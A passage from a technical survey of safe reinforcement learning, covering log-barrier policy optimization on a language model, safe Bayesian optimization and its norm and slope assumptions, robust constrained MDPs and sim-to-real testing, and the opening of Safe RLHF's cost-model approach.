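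Each method ran for 300 updates with three seeds, starting from a slack of about 0.89. The estimated slack was negative for 43.5% of the primal-dual method's iterates and fell as low as −0.51. For ZO-LBPG, it never fell below 0.025. ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94. The primal-dual method's feasible iterates alone reached 2.86, so about two-fifths of its lead came from infeasible policies. Training for helpfulness alone reached 3.52 but reduced the slack to about −0.9.

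The slack estimates have a standard error of about 0.05, so an estimate of 0.025 doesn't by itself show that the policy was feasible. But 0.025 was the lowest of several hundred estimates, and the lowest of that many is usually below the true value. ZO-LBPG's slack settled near 0.17. If the true slack had stayed exactly there, the lowest estimate would typically have been about three standard errors below it, at roughly 0.02. The true slack was therefore probably never as small as 0.025.

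The evidence about trial policies is weaker here than in the synthetic problem. Each trial policy produced only one response, so Chen and colleagues could check only the average slack of the 512 trial policies in an update. That average was never significantly negative for ZO-LBPG, but some of the individual policies could still have been infeasible.

The number of judgments is also a practical obstacle. At these settings, each update takes 524,288 yes-or-no answers, and a run of 300 updates takes about 157 million. Only simulated evaluators can supply that many. People's answers may also deviate from the assumed link function, and collecting more answers would not correct the resulting error.

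### How far the theorem covers these runs

The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates. This bound is −99 for the synthetic runs, which used 2,000 updates and a δ of 0.05, and −29 for the language model runs, which used 300 updates and a δ of 0.1. Because both bounds are negative, the theorem guarantees nothing about the safety of these runs. A smaller δ would easily fix this. Setting δ to 0.000025 would give 95% confidence over 2,000 updates and multiply the part of the width that comes from sampling by only about 1.5.

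The widths are a bigger problem. For the slack, the theorem's width includes a sampling term of

(G + L) × √(2ι/N_c)

where N_c is the number of trajectories per update. G is the largest possible discounted total, which is 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. L is the steepest slope of the inverse link function, about 790 here, because near-unanimous answers say very little about the exact score. ι is ln(2(2m + 1)/δ) + 1/4, or about 5.9. With 2,048 trajectories, this term alone is about 60, and the allowance for bias from having only 64 evaluators adds about 1,200. The smallest starting slack was 0.26. With these widths, ZO-LBPG could not have taken a single step.

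Chen and colleagues instead computed the widths from the measured spread of the data, using about 2.5 standard errors in the synthetic runs and 2.86 for the language model. This is reasonable in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. Measured spread can miss rare bad outcomes, such as the van that seldom blocks the lane but stays all day when it does.

The theorem's full requirement is far larger still, and it can be worked out from the formulas in the paper. The first gives the constant in the floor:

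c = 3/2 × (ℓ / (18 m L_V))^m

Here L_V is the fastest rate at which any score can change, and ℓ is the rate at which some direction is sure to improve all the small slacks. ℓ cannot exceed L_V, so with three constraints c is at most 1.5 × (1/54)³, or about 0.0000095. With η at 0.05, the guaranteed floor is a slack of less than 0.0000005. The permitted error in the slack is

w = 3c²η² / (64 m L_V)

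The runs used 0.5 as an upper bound on the measured slopes. Taking that for L_V gives a w of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The number of trajectories per update is then

N_c = 18 (G + L)² ι / w²

which comes to about 10³⁶. Leaving out L, as if evaluators reported exact scores, still gives about 10³², while the runs used 512 to 2,048. With a single constraint, as in the language model test, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ responses per update, against the 1,024 used.

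Chen and colleagues also replaced the theoretical bound on curvature in their runs. For this type of policy and a discount factor of 0.85, the general formula gives about 110, but they used 0.5, five times the largest curvature they measured along the runs. A company that wants its first run to be safe could not set the bound this way, because it has no earlier runs to measure. The trial policies were also much further from the current one than the theorem allows. The shortest permitted shift in the synthetic runs was 0.05, about 100,000 times what the theorem's formula gives with the same numbers.

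So the theorem does not certify either experiment, but this does not imply that the clean record was luck. Most of the theorem's enormous sample size is needed to keep the slack above a floor and to converge to a nearly optimal policy. To keep an iterate feasible, the half-slack rule requires only a lower bound on the slack, an upper bound on its rate of change and a bound on the curvature. These bounds must be valid but need not be tight.

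A step can stay within the limit even when the lower bound exceeds the true slack. Each step uses at most half of the bound, so it can cross the limit only if the bound is more than twice the true slack. In the language model runs, with a slack of 0.17 and a standard error of 0.05, the slack estimate would have to be too high by about 0.31, or more than six standard errors, which almost never happens under a normal approximation. Each update also measures the slack on fresh responses, so the optimizer's curse does not affect this estimate.

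The other two bounds are less secure. The theorem's width w_g covers errors in every direction at once, but the runs measured the spread only in the direction of the step, which was itself chosen using the same data. The slack may therefore fall faster than estimated. The curvature bound is a measured value with a safety factor of five. Both bounds seem to have held in one small random problem and in a model with eight adjustable parameters. For a policy with millions of parameters, nobody could measure the curvature in every direction, and a step that is safe under the assumed bound might actually be unsafe.

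ZO-LBPG guarantees that every iterate and every trial policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − Tδ. The guarantee assumes that training starts from a known safe policy, that the assumed link function and smoothness bounds are correct, and that each update uses the required number of samples. With batches small enough to be practical, safety depends on confidence bounds and a curvature estimate that the theorem does not cover.

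## Safe Bayesian optimization and the constants it assumes

Chen and colleagues could set the curvature bound in their log-barrier experiments because they had earlier runs to measure. Safe Bayesian optimization also needs a number that limits how sharply safety can change from one setting to another. This number has to be right before the first trial, but in practice users have guessed it.

Bayesian optimization tunes a few parameters when trials are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings that are safe according to the model. Engineers use it to tune robot controllers, for example. SafeOpt uses only the parameter setting and the noisy result of each episode, not what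 happens during it.

### One step with a single dial

Suppose the van software has a dial from 0 to 10. At 0 a van always looks for legal parking, and at 10 it always stops at the door. Each setting is a policy with its own true slack. The company tests a setting for 400 shifts, so its estimate of the slack has a standard error of 40/√400, or 2 minutes. The company already knows that setting 2 is safe, and a test there gives an estimated slack of 12 minutes.

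To judge untested settings, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Given the trials so far, it provides a mean and a standard deviation for the slack at every setting. These depend on the kernel, a formula for how closely related the slacks at two settings should be. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = 100 × exp(−(x − x′)² / 8)

The company chooses both numbers. The 100 means that slacks typically vary by about 10 minutes, and the 8 means that settings much less than 2 apart should have similar slacks. After one trial at setting 2 with result y, the model gives

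mean at x = k(x, 2) × y / (100 + 4)

variance at x = 100 − k(x, 2)² / (100 + 4)

where 4 is the square of the standard error. The lower confidence bound is the mean minus a multiplier times the standard deviation.

| Setting | Mean slack | Standard deviation | Lower bound, multiplier 2 | Lower bound, multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
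| 3 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | −9.1 | −17.1 |

A setting passes if its lower bound is at least zero. With a multiplier of 2, the company may turn the dial up to 3. With a multiplier of 3, it must stop at about 2.6. With any multiplier above 5.9, even a setting of 2 fails.

Among the settings that pass, SafeOpt considers those that could be the best and those that could show more settings to be safe, and it tries the most uncertain of these. Here that is a setting at the edge of the safe range, such as 3. If the test at 3 gives a slack of 8, the lower bound at 3.5 rises from −4.7 to about 0.6 (with a multiplier of 2), so the company may try 3.5 next.

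This is the version popular in robotics. The original algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on the slope of the curve. If the slack changes by at most 5 minutes per unit of the dial, a lower bound of 7.6 minutes on the slack at setting 2 makes every setting within 1.5 units of it safe.

### The theorem and the norm

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and that it eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. As with OptPess-LP, the confidence bounds hold for all settings and all trials at once, which protects them from the optimizer's curse. The proof requires a safe starting setting, a known slope bound, bounded noise and a multiplier of √β, where

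β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the trial number, and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the curve. B is an upper bound on the square of the curve's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. In the van example, with δ at 0.05, the second term alone makes the multiplier greater than 100.

A newer bound is much tighter. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a multiplier that, for noise of the size the model assumes, is

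B + √(2 ln(det(I + K/σ²) / δ))

where B now bounds the norm itself, σ is the standard error and K lists the kernel values between the tested settings. After one trial the determinant is 1 + 100/4 = 26, so the second term is about 3.5. The company can calculate that term, but it has to supply B. If it chooses a B above about 2.3, the multiplier exceeds 5.9 and the search cannot start.

The norm depends on the kernel. Each curve the kernel can express is a weighted sum of bumps with the kernel's shape, or a limit of such sums. For a sum with weights aᵢ and centres xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j. Curves that change sharply need large weights of opposite sign, so they have a large norm.

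In the van example, any curve with a slack of 12 at setting 2 has a norm of at least 1.2. A curve that then falls to −5 at setting 3 has a norm of at least 3.5. If the company assumes that the norm is at most 2, it also assumes that no such drop exists. It cannot confirm this from the trial at setting 2, because curves with and without the drop can have the same slack there.

More trials don't solve the problem because finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The smallest-norm curve that fits the data has a norm no larger than the true curve's, and the true curve may dip between the tested points. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound.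 A user can't simply choose a very large bound either, because the search may then never leave its starting point.

### What a fixed multiplier does

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that uses a multiplier the theory supports. Published programs set it to 2, 3 or 4 instead. The theorem treats the true curve as fixed, and the bound has to hold at every setting and after every trial. The case for a multiplier of 2 is weaker, because it assumes the true curve is a random draw from the Gaussian process and considers one setting at a time. Under that assumption, the curve would lie below the lower bound at any given setting 2.3% of the time.

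One experiment tested the confidence bounds alone on 100 random curves with a norm of 10. For each curve, it drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the whole curve lay within two standard deviations of the mean. On average, the curve left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across curves was 3,882, so some curves probably left the band most of the time and others hardly ever.

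A curve can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran the full algorithm. They used 100 curves, with 10,000 runs per curve and 20 trials per run. Every version had a valid slope bound, calculated from the true curve and increased by 10%. The versions with a calculated multiplier used δ = 0.01. LoSBO, in the last row, is their own alternative.

| Version | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Final performance |
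|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting gets from the safety threshold to the curve's maximum.

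With the fixed multiplier, the worst curve had at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of its 10,000 runs. A designer would normally respond by raising the multiplier, but tuning it this way involves observing the violations that SafeOpt is meant to prevent.

These failure rates depend on the chosen norm of 10. The recommended multiplier for such curves is always above 10, so 2 was bound to be far too small, yet it still kept about 96% of runs safe. The correct norm bound kept all one million runs safe, though the theorem allows failures in 1% of them, but it was so conservative that almost a third of the runs could not start. So the experiment doesn't measure how often a fixed multiplier fails on real robots, but it does show that the failure rate can be high on a particular curve, even with the right kernel and slope bound.

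The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues tested a kernel that assumed similarity across four times the true distance, and violations occurred even with the correct norm.

### Two replacements for the fixed multiplier

The simpler of the two proposals, Real-β-SafeOpt, is SafeOpt with the newer, calculated multiplier. It keeps the theorem's guarantee, but the user still has to know a norm bound.

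LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) does not need one. After a trial with result y, it adds every setting x that satisfies

y − E − L × (distance from the tested setting to x) ≥ threshold

where L bounds the slope and E bounds the noise. With a result of 12, an L of 5 and an E of 6, every setting within 1.2 units is safe. The proof takes one line: the true value at the tested setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L per unit. If both bounds are right, every trial is safe with certainty.

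LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try, but errors in that model can no longer make a trial unsafe, so the user can tune the multiplier without affecting safety. Sui and colleagues' theorem already assumed a slope bound and bounded noise, so LoSBO needs fewer assumptions for safety than the original. But it has no theorem guaranteeing that it will find the best reachable setting, although it did well in the experiments.

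LoSBO had no safety violations in the table, which supports the proof more than it shows that users can supply the constants. Fiedler and colleagues took the slope bound from the true curve, which a user would not have, and generated the noise within a known range. They argue that engineers can at least interpret a maximum slope and relate it to what they know about a machine. That is an advantage over the norm, but Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider the slope similarly hard to estimate.

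They also give an example in which the slope is steepest where the system becomes unsafe. Suppose a controller multiplies a machine's distance from its target by *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to almost nothing if *a* is 0.9999, but has grown by a factor of about 22,000 if *a* is 1.0001. A slope bound that covers this jump would be so large that LoSBO could hardly explore.

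The noise bound E can also be an obstacle. A sensor may have a known maximum error, but the van company averages shifts whose costs vary widely. The company knows for certain only that an average cannot be negative, so it could underestimate a safe policy's cost by as much as 25 minutes. With an E of 25, LoSBO would never certify a new setting.

### The case for the fixed multiplier

SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier has worked on real machines. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) reports a successful demonstration on a flying quadrotor with a multiplier of 2. According to the paper, the method needs only the controller's structure and safe initial parameters, which are enough to run the program but not enough for the theorem to apply. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension for robot learning, used a multiplier of 3. Fiedler and colleagues themselves accept such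 results as evidence that a fixed multiplier can be a useful heuristic.

The performance curves of real controllers may well be smoother than random curves with a norm of 10, in which case a multiplier of 2 or 3 may be enough. But, as with the benchmarks, a few runs without violations are weak evidence. At the simulation's average failure rate of 3.95%, ten runs would all be free of violations 67% of the time. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are "cautious" in practice and do not ensure hard safety constraints. Caution may be all an engineer needs for a drone that can survive a crash, but an unmeasured failure rate is much harder to accept in a medical device.

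### Attempts to estimate or avoid the norm

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm during the search. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random curves that fit the trials so far, calculates each curve's norm and uses one of the largest as the bound. The proof assumes that the true curve's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random curves' norms. They acknowledge that this assumption amounts to prior knowledge about the unknown function.

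In a test on 200 artificial curves, the estimate was too low for only two. The test was favourable, because the curves were built in much the same way as the random ones, from kernel bumps with random centres and weights. The method also tuned the controller of a real rotary pendulum in 30 trials without a violation. At the settings used, however, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 89%, and that guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence.

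Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by fitting a curve to its growth as the data become denser and extrapolating. The method needs noise-free measurements, safe access to the whole range of settings and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It can help engineers who want to approximate a controller they can already compute, but it does not help with SafeOpt, where trials are noisy and the safe settings are not yet known.

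A third approach drops the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution that the user can sample. The method draws many functions that fit the data and uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as confidence bounds. This allows functions with sudden jumps, provided that the chosen distribution includes them. For a dial with 1,000 positions and a 5% chance of error, the method requires more than 40,000 sampled functions. These are generated by computer and require no extra trials, and the method tuned a real pendulum in 20 trials without a violation. But the guarantee depends entirely on the chosen distribution, so if it contains no functions with a steep drop, the bounds will not allow for one.

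Other recent work keeps the original assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles more kinds of noise but assumes the norm is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known norm bound for the errors in its model of the environment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions that LoSBO has been applied to steering control in cars, and adds that finding a valid slope bound is not trivial in practice.

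SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe. This requires a kernel that suits the unknown function, and the designer must supply a safe starting setting and valid bounds on the function's norm, its slope and the noise. If the width of the confidence intervals is instead set with a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4, SafeOpt still searches cautiously, but its failure rate is unknown.

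## Robust constrained decision problems: planning for the worst plausible model

SafeOpt uses only the result of each episode. A company with a model of its vans' surroundings, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action, can calculate a policy's expected cost before any van follows it. But the model may be wrong, and the optimizer's curse applies to any policy chosen for its low predicted cost. Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of models, the uncertainty set 𝒰, and requires the cost limit to hold for all of them:

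the highest J_C(π, P) over all models P in 𝒰 ≤ d

J_C(π, P) is the expected cost of policy π under model P. Among the policies whose expected cost stays within the limit for every model in the set, the planner looks for the one with the highest worst-case reward. Researchers call this problem a robust CMDP. If the true environment is in the set, all of these policies are feasible in it, so the optimizer's curse cannot lead the planner to choose an infeasible one.

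### Sampling error and simulator error

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes the uncertainty set as all plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with a historical dataset. Used this way, the set covers sampling error. Counts from real shifts fix its centre and a confidence bound fixes its size, so it shrinks as the company drives more, and it contains the true environment with a stated probability. (OptPess-LP pursues the same aim by adding confidence terms to its estimated costs.)

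The set can also cover the gap between a simulator and reality. It is then centred on the simulator, and the designer chooses its size by judgment, without a known probability that it contains the real environment. More simulated shifts would not improve that judgment. For the simulator whose cyclists never swerve, the set protects real cyclists only if the designer made it wide enough to include swerving.

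Data from the real environment can also narrow this gap. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a short list of numbers and estimates the list for the real one from N real samples. The deployed policy's cost is then at most d + L × ε(N), where ε(N) is the expected error in the list and L bounds how fast the cost can change as the list changes. The excess over d goes to zero as ε(N) does, but only if some list of numbers describes the real environment correctly.

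### From 1,000 visits to a worst-case cost

Suppose the company's table has 10 situations and 4 actions, and its records contain 1,000 visits to each of the 40 combinations. The L1 distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences. By a standard bound, with 95% probability all 40 sets of estimated probabilities are within

√(2/1000 × ln((2¹⁰ − 2) × 40/0.05)) ≈ 0.17

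of the true ones. Half of this radius, 0.0825 before rounding, is the most probability that an estimate can have assigned to the wrong situations.

The planner finds the worst model by moving that much probability from the next situation with the lowest future cost to the one with the highest. If an action leads to future costs of 2, 5 and 9 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 3.3, and the shift raises it to about 3.9. The planner repeats this for every situation and action until the future costs stop changing.

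With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total cost cannot exceed 10. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a simple formula for how far a wrong model can misstate a policy's cost. When only the transition probabilities are wrong, it comes to

1/(1 − γ) × γ × 0.0825/(1 − γ) = 10 × 0.9 × 0.0825/0.1 ≈ 7.4

With a cost limit of 5, no policy could pass with a margin of 7.4, but the table shows that this margin is larger than necessary.

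| Calculation | Largest error in expected cost |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 7.4 |
| Exact chance of having left the model's path | 4.3 |
| Future costs of any two situations differ by at most 2 | 1.5 |
| Every action had the same outcome on all 1,000 visits | 0.6 |
| Simple formula with 100,000 visits each | 0.74 |

The simple formula puts the chance that reality has departed from the model's prediction after t steps at 0.0825t, which exceeds 1 from the thirteenth step. Using the exact limit, 1 − 0.9175ᵗ, lowers the error to 4.3. The third row needs no extra data. Misplaced probability does little harm if all situations have similar future costs, and the planner can check this in its own model. A worst-case calculation for the specific problem therefore usually gives a much smaller margin than a general formula.

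The fourth row uses a better-shaped uncertainty set. If an action led to the same situation 1,000 times in a row, the chance of any other outcome is at most about 0.0067, because a larger chance would almost certainly have shown up. The L1 radius does not account for this and allows 0.0825. Collecting more data also works, but slowly, since cutting the error tenfold takes 4 million recorded steps instead of 40,000.

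All these sets are rectangular, which means the planner may choose the worst probabilities for each situation and action separately. It therefore plans for all 40 estimates being wrong in the most harmful direction at once. Simulator errors often have a common cause, such as worn brakes, so a set that ties them together would be smaller and more realistic. However, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, note that for sets without any rectangular structure, even approximating one policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. The step-by-step method above is fast for rectangular sets.

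### Different worst models for reward and cost

The first methods for robust CMDPs adapted Lagrangian training. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel and others, 2020) combined constrained and robust decision problems and proposed a policy gradient method that penalizes worst-case cost. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wang, Miao and Zou object that this method's update treats the worst model as fixed. The worst model changes with the policy, so the update doesn't follow the true gradient of the worst-case value and may not improve the policy.

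Wang and colleagues use the true slope in a primal-dual algorithm that trains on worst-case reward and cost. Each update also slightly shrinks the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost constraint, which has a steadying effect like the friction in Müller and colleagues' method. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and that the resulting policy meets the limit for every model in the set. They do not prove that its reward is close to the best possible.

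The usual optimality proof fails for robust CMDPs. In an ordinary CMDP, reward minus the Lagrange multiplier times cost is a total reward in a single environment, so standard methods can maximize it. In a robust CMDP, the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost, and in that case the combined objective is not a total reward in any single environment.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a machine that is either working or in maintenance. The machine earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, and the constraint sets a minimum discounted time in maintenance. While working, it can request maintenance, and the request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for reward is that requests often succeed,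 while the worst case for maintenance time is that they rarely do.

With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required maintenance time of 0.1, the best policy requests maintenance on 42% of working steps and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. (The paper requires a maintenance time of 1, which no policy can meet because the worst-case maintenance time never exceeds 0.22.) A Lagrangian method never settles on 42%, because for any Lagrange multiplier the best response is to request maintenance either always or never. The two are equally good at the critical multiplier, but never requesting maintenance violates the constraint, and always requesting it reduces the reward to 1.455.

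In an ordinary CMDP, if the company tossed a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the two policies, some single policy would give the same reward and maintenance time. Here, a coin that picks "always" 45% of the time meets the requirement with a worst-case reward of 1.755. A single policy must make requests 42% of the time to match the coin's maintenance time when requests rarely succeed, but 37% of the time to match its reward when they often succeed, so no single policy can do both. The difference between 1.755 and 1.727 is the duality gap, the amount by which the Lagrangian calculation overstates what one policy can achieve. The gap is small in this example, and tossing the coin closes it, but a company may not want to deploy an infeasible policy in 55% of its episodes.

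### The epigraph method and its erratum

Even with the right Lagrange multiplier, gradient methods can get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models, in which changing the policy improves the objective under one model but worsens the constraint value under the other. The two gradients cancel, so training stops at a poor policy.

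Their epigraph method avoids adding the slopes. It sets a target for the objective and treats it as one more constraint. Each update then works only on the most violated constraint. The algorithm sets a harder target if it finds a policy that meets every constraint and an easier one if it doesn't, halving the range of possible targets each time. They announced it as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP, using on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations.

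An erratum on the paper's first page now withdraws that guarantee. The proof assumed that averaging several slopes could not make a poor policy look stationary. But slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero, even though each one alone shows a way to improve. The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues gives a counterexample with three situations and two models. Small gradient steps that start from a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 never get away from it, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. They also prove that with several cost limits, deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard, even for a rectangular set.

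These results concern the search for a policy and don't affect the safety check. For a rectangular set, the company can still calculate the worst-case cost of any policy the search produces and reject it if that cost exceeds the limit. A failed search therefore loses reward but does not make an unsafe policy look safe. With a single cost limit, the company can also efficiently find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, so it can at least tell whether a feasible policy exists.

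The epigraph method may also work well even without its guarantee. In the 2024 experiments, which used random problems with five constraints and 10 seeds, it quickly found feasible policies in all three settings, while the Lagrangian methods failed to do so in some.

Ma and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers in another way. Their algorithm, RRPO, applies CRPO's switching rule to worst-case values and keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. Its theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation, but each bound includes a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, which more training does not remove. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term, a mistake that came to light in public review. The epigraph guarantee also failed, so a new optimality theorem for robust CMDPs deserves some caution until others have checked it.

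### Training in one environment and testing in another

Ma and colleagues tested RRPO against ordinary CRPO in environments that differed from the training environment. In a small grid world, every move succeeded during training, but moves could slip during the test. The shortest route to the target passed close to forbidden squares. CRPO learned that route, which is safe only if no move slips, while RRPO learned a longer one. Each additional step reduces the reward by 0.1.

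One test of RRPO used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. Each step above a set speed added 1 to the cost. RRPO and the algorithm it was compared with both learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO had a much lower cost under the stronger gravity. On a running task with a limit on energy use, a robust method without the constraint scored highest but broke the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and scored higher than a robust primal-dual method.

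These tests support the idea that training for a range of environments reduces violations when the environment changes. But the tests favour this approach, because the researchers chose the changes. Performance under 20% stronger gravity is weak evidence of performance under a fault that nobody included in the set.

### Disagreement between learned models

When a robot's positions and speeds are continuous, a certified set can't be built from a table of counts. The common substitute, used in SOOPER, is the disagreement among an ensemble of models.

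Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, add learned models to CPO so that it can train partly on model-generated data. They prove a bound on the new policy's cost that depends on how much the policy changes and on the model's largest error in any situation. If the policy doesn't change, the error term is zero, however bad the model is, because real data already give the current policy's cost.

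Nobody can calculate the largest error, so the program uses averages instead of maxima, and the ensemble's disagreement instead of the distance from the true environment. When disagreement rises, it mixes in more real data and generates shorter episodes. The limit on disagreement comes from how much the models disagree on a first batch of data, so it doesn't limit the true error either.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than methods without a model. On a task where a four-legged robot had to avoid walls, it accumulated a cost of 18,000 before it produced a feasible policy with a given reward, compared with 527,000 for CPO. It kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training, but did far less total harm because training was so much shorter. That may be preferable for a company that trains on real streets. The comparison used only four seeds for the new method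 and two for the others, and Zanger and colleagues report poor results in preliminary tests on Safety Gym.

*SPiDR* (2025) applies ensembles to the gap between simulator and reality. In theory, each step's cost should increase by

γL/(1 − γ) × (distance between the simulator's prediction and reality)

where L limits how sharply future cost can change from one situation to a nearby one. A policy that meets the limit with these raised costs also meets it in reality. But the distance is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR runs several simulators with randomly varied settings and uses the spread of their predictions instead.

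The spread between the simulators' predictions can be small even when all of them are wrong. Suppose five simulators with different tyre settings all predict a braking distance between 4.0 and 4.2 metres, but the van needs 6 metres because the real road is wet. The spread is only 0.2 metres, but the predictions are about 2 metres too short. More simulators of the same kind would give similarly close predictions. The theorem would cover the program only if the penalty were at least as large as the true one in the situations the policy visits, and we cannot establish that from the simulators alone.

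### Testing the policy instead of trusting the set

Tangri and Calliess compared SPiDR with methods that use data from the real ("production") environment. Their method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in the simulator but tests it on recorded episodes of the safe policy already in use. If the candidate is twice as likely as the current policy to take a recorded action, the costs from that step on count double. Dejavu deploys the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its reweighted cost is within the limit. The bound remains valid however often the program checks it, and all later tests share a fixed allowance for failure. The experiments set this allowance at 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the initial policy.

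A poor simulator therefore makes Dejavu need more data, or leaves it unable to approve a candidate, but does not weaken its guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the current policy generates independent episodes in an environment that doesn't change, and the weights stay below a known cap. If the weights exceed the cap, the program cuts them off, which makes the estimated cost too low.

The comparison covered three simulated tasks with 20 seeds each, using a training simulator that was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu and SPiDR stayed safe on all three tasks, and Dejavu earned more reward. SPiDR used no production data for training, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty separately for each production environment, which a company could not do before its first deployment. CPO, trained directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that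 exceeded the limit. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved on its initial policy.

If a policy's worst-case expected cost over the uncertainty set is within the limit, the policy satisfies the constraint in every environment in the set. This guarantee covers the real environment only if the set contains it. Counts of transitions observed in the real environment can establish that with a stated probability, but agreement among simulators or learned models cannot.

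## Language models: Safe RLHF and a statistical test before release

Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu tests a candidate policy on recorded episodes before deployment. Such tests are easier to run on a language model, which can answer thousands of held-out prompts without anyone acting on the answers. Measuring the cost is harder, because no instrument can record how harmful a paragraph is the way a clock can record how long a van blocks a cycle lane. Researchers therefore train a second model to predict how people would judge the paragraph.

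### Learning the cost from human judgments

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the situation and the complete response is a single action, so each episode has one step.

Paid raters label each response as safe or unsafe, where safe means it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare responses to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgments train a cost model. When raters gave only one overall preference, they agreed 62% of the time. Asking about the two qualities separately raised agreement to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, which still leaves considerable disagreement about what the cost should be.

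The cost model C gives each response a number. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that raters find response A more harmful than B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B))))

If A's cost is 2 higher than B's, the formula gives 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs, so Dai and colleagues add a term that uses the safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point. By the same formula, a rater should have an 88% chance of calling a response unsafe if its cost is 2, and a 50% chance if its cost is 0.

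Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty and is adjusted using a moving average of the cost. Like any Lagrange multiplier, it can oscillate. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset very harmful ones in the average.

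The Safe RLHF team fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, each with new judgments and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful responses. Raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. This improvement was measured with human labels rather than the cost model's scores, though the same team put together the evaluation prompts.

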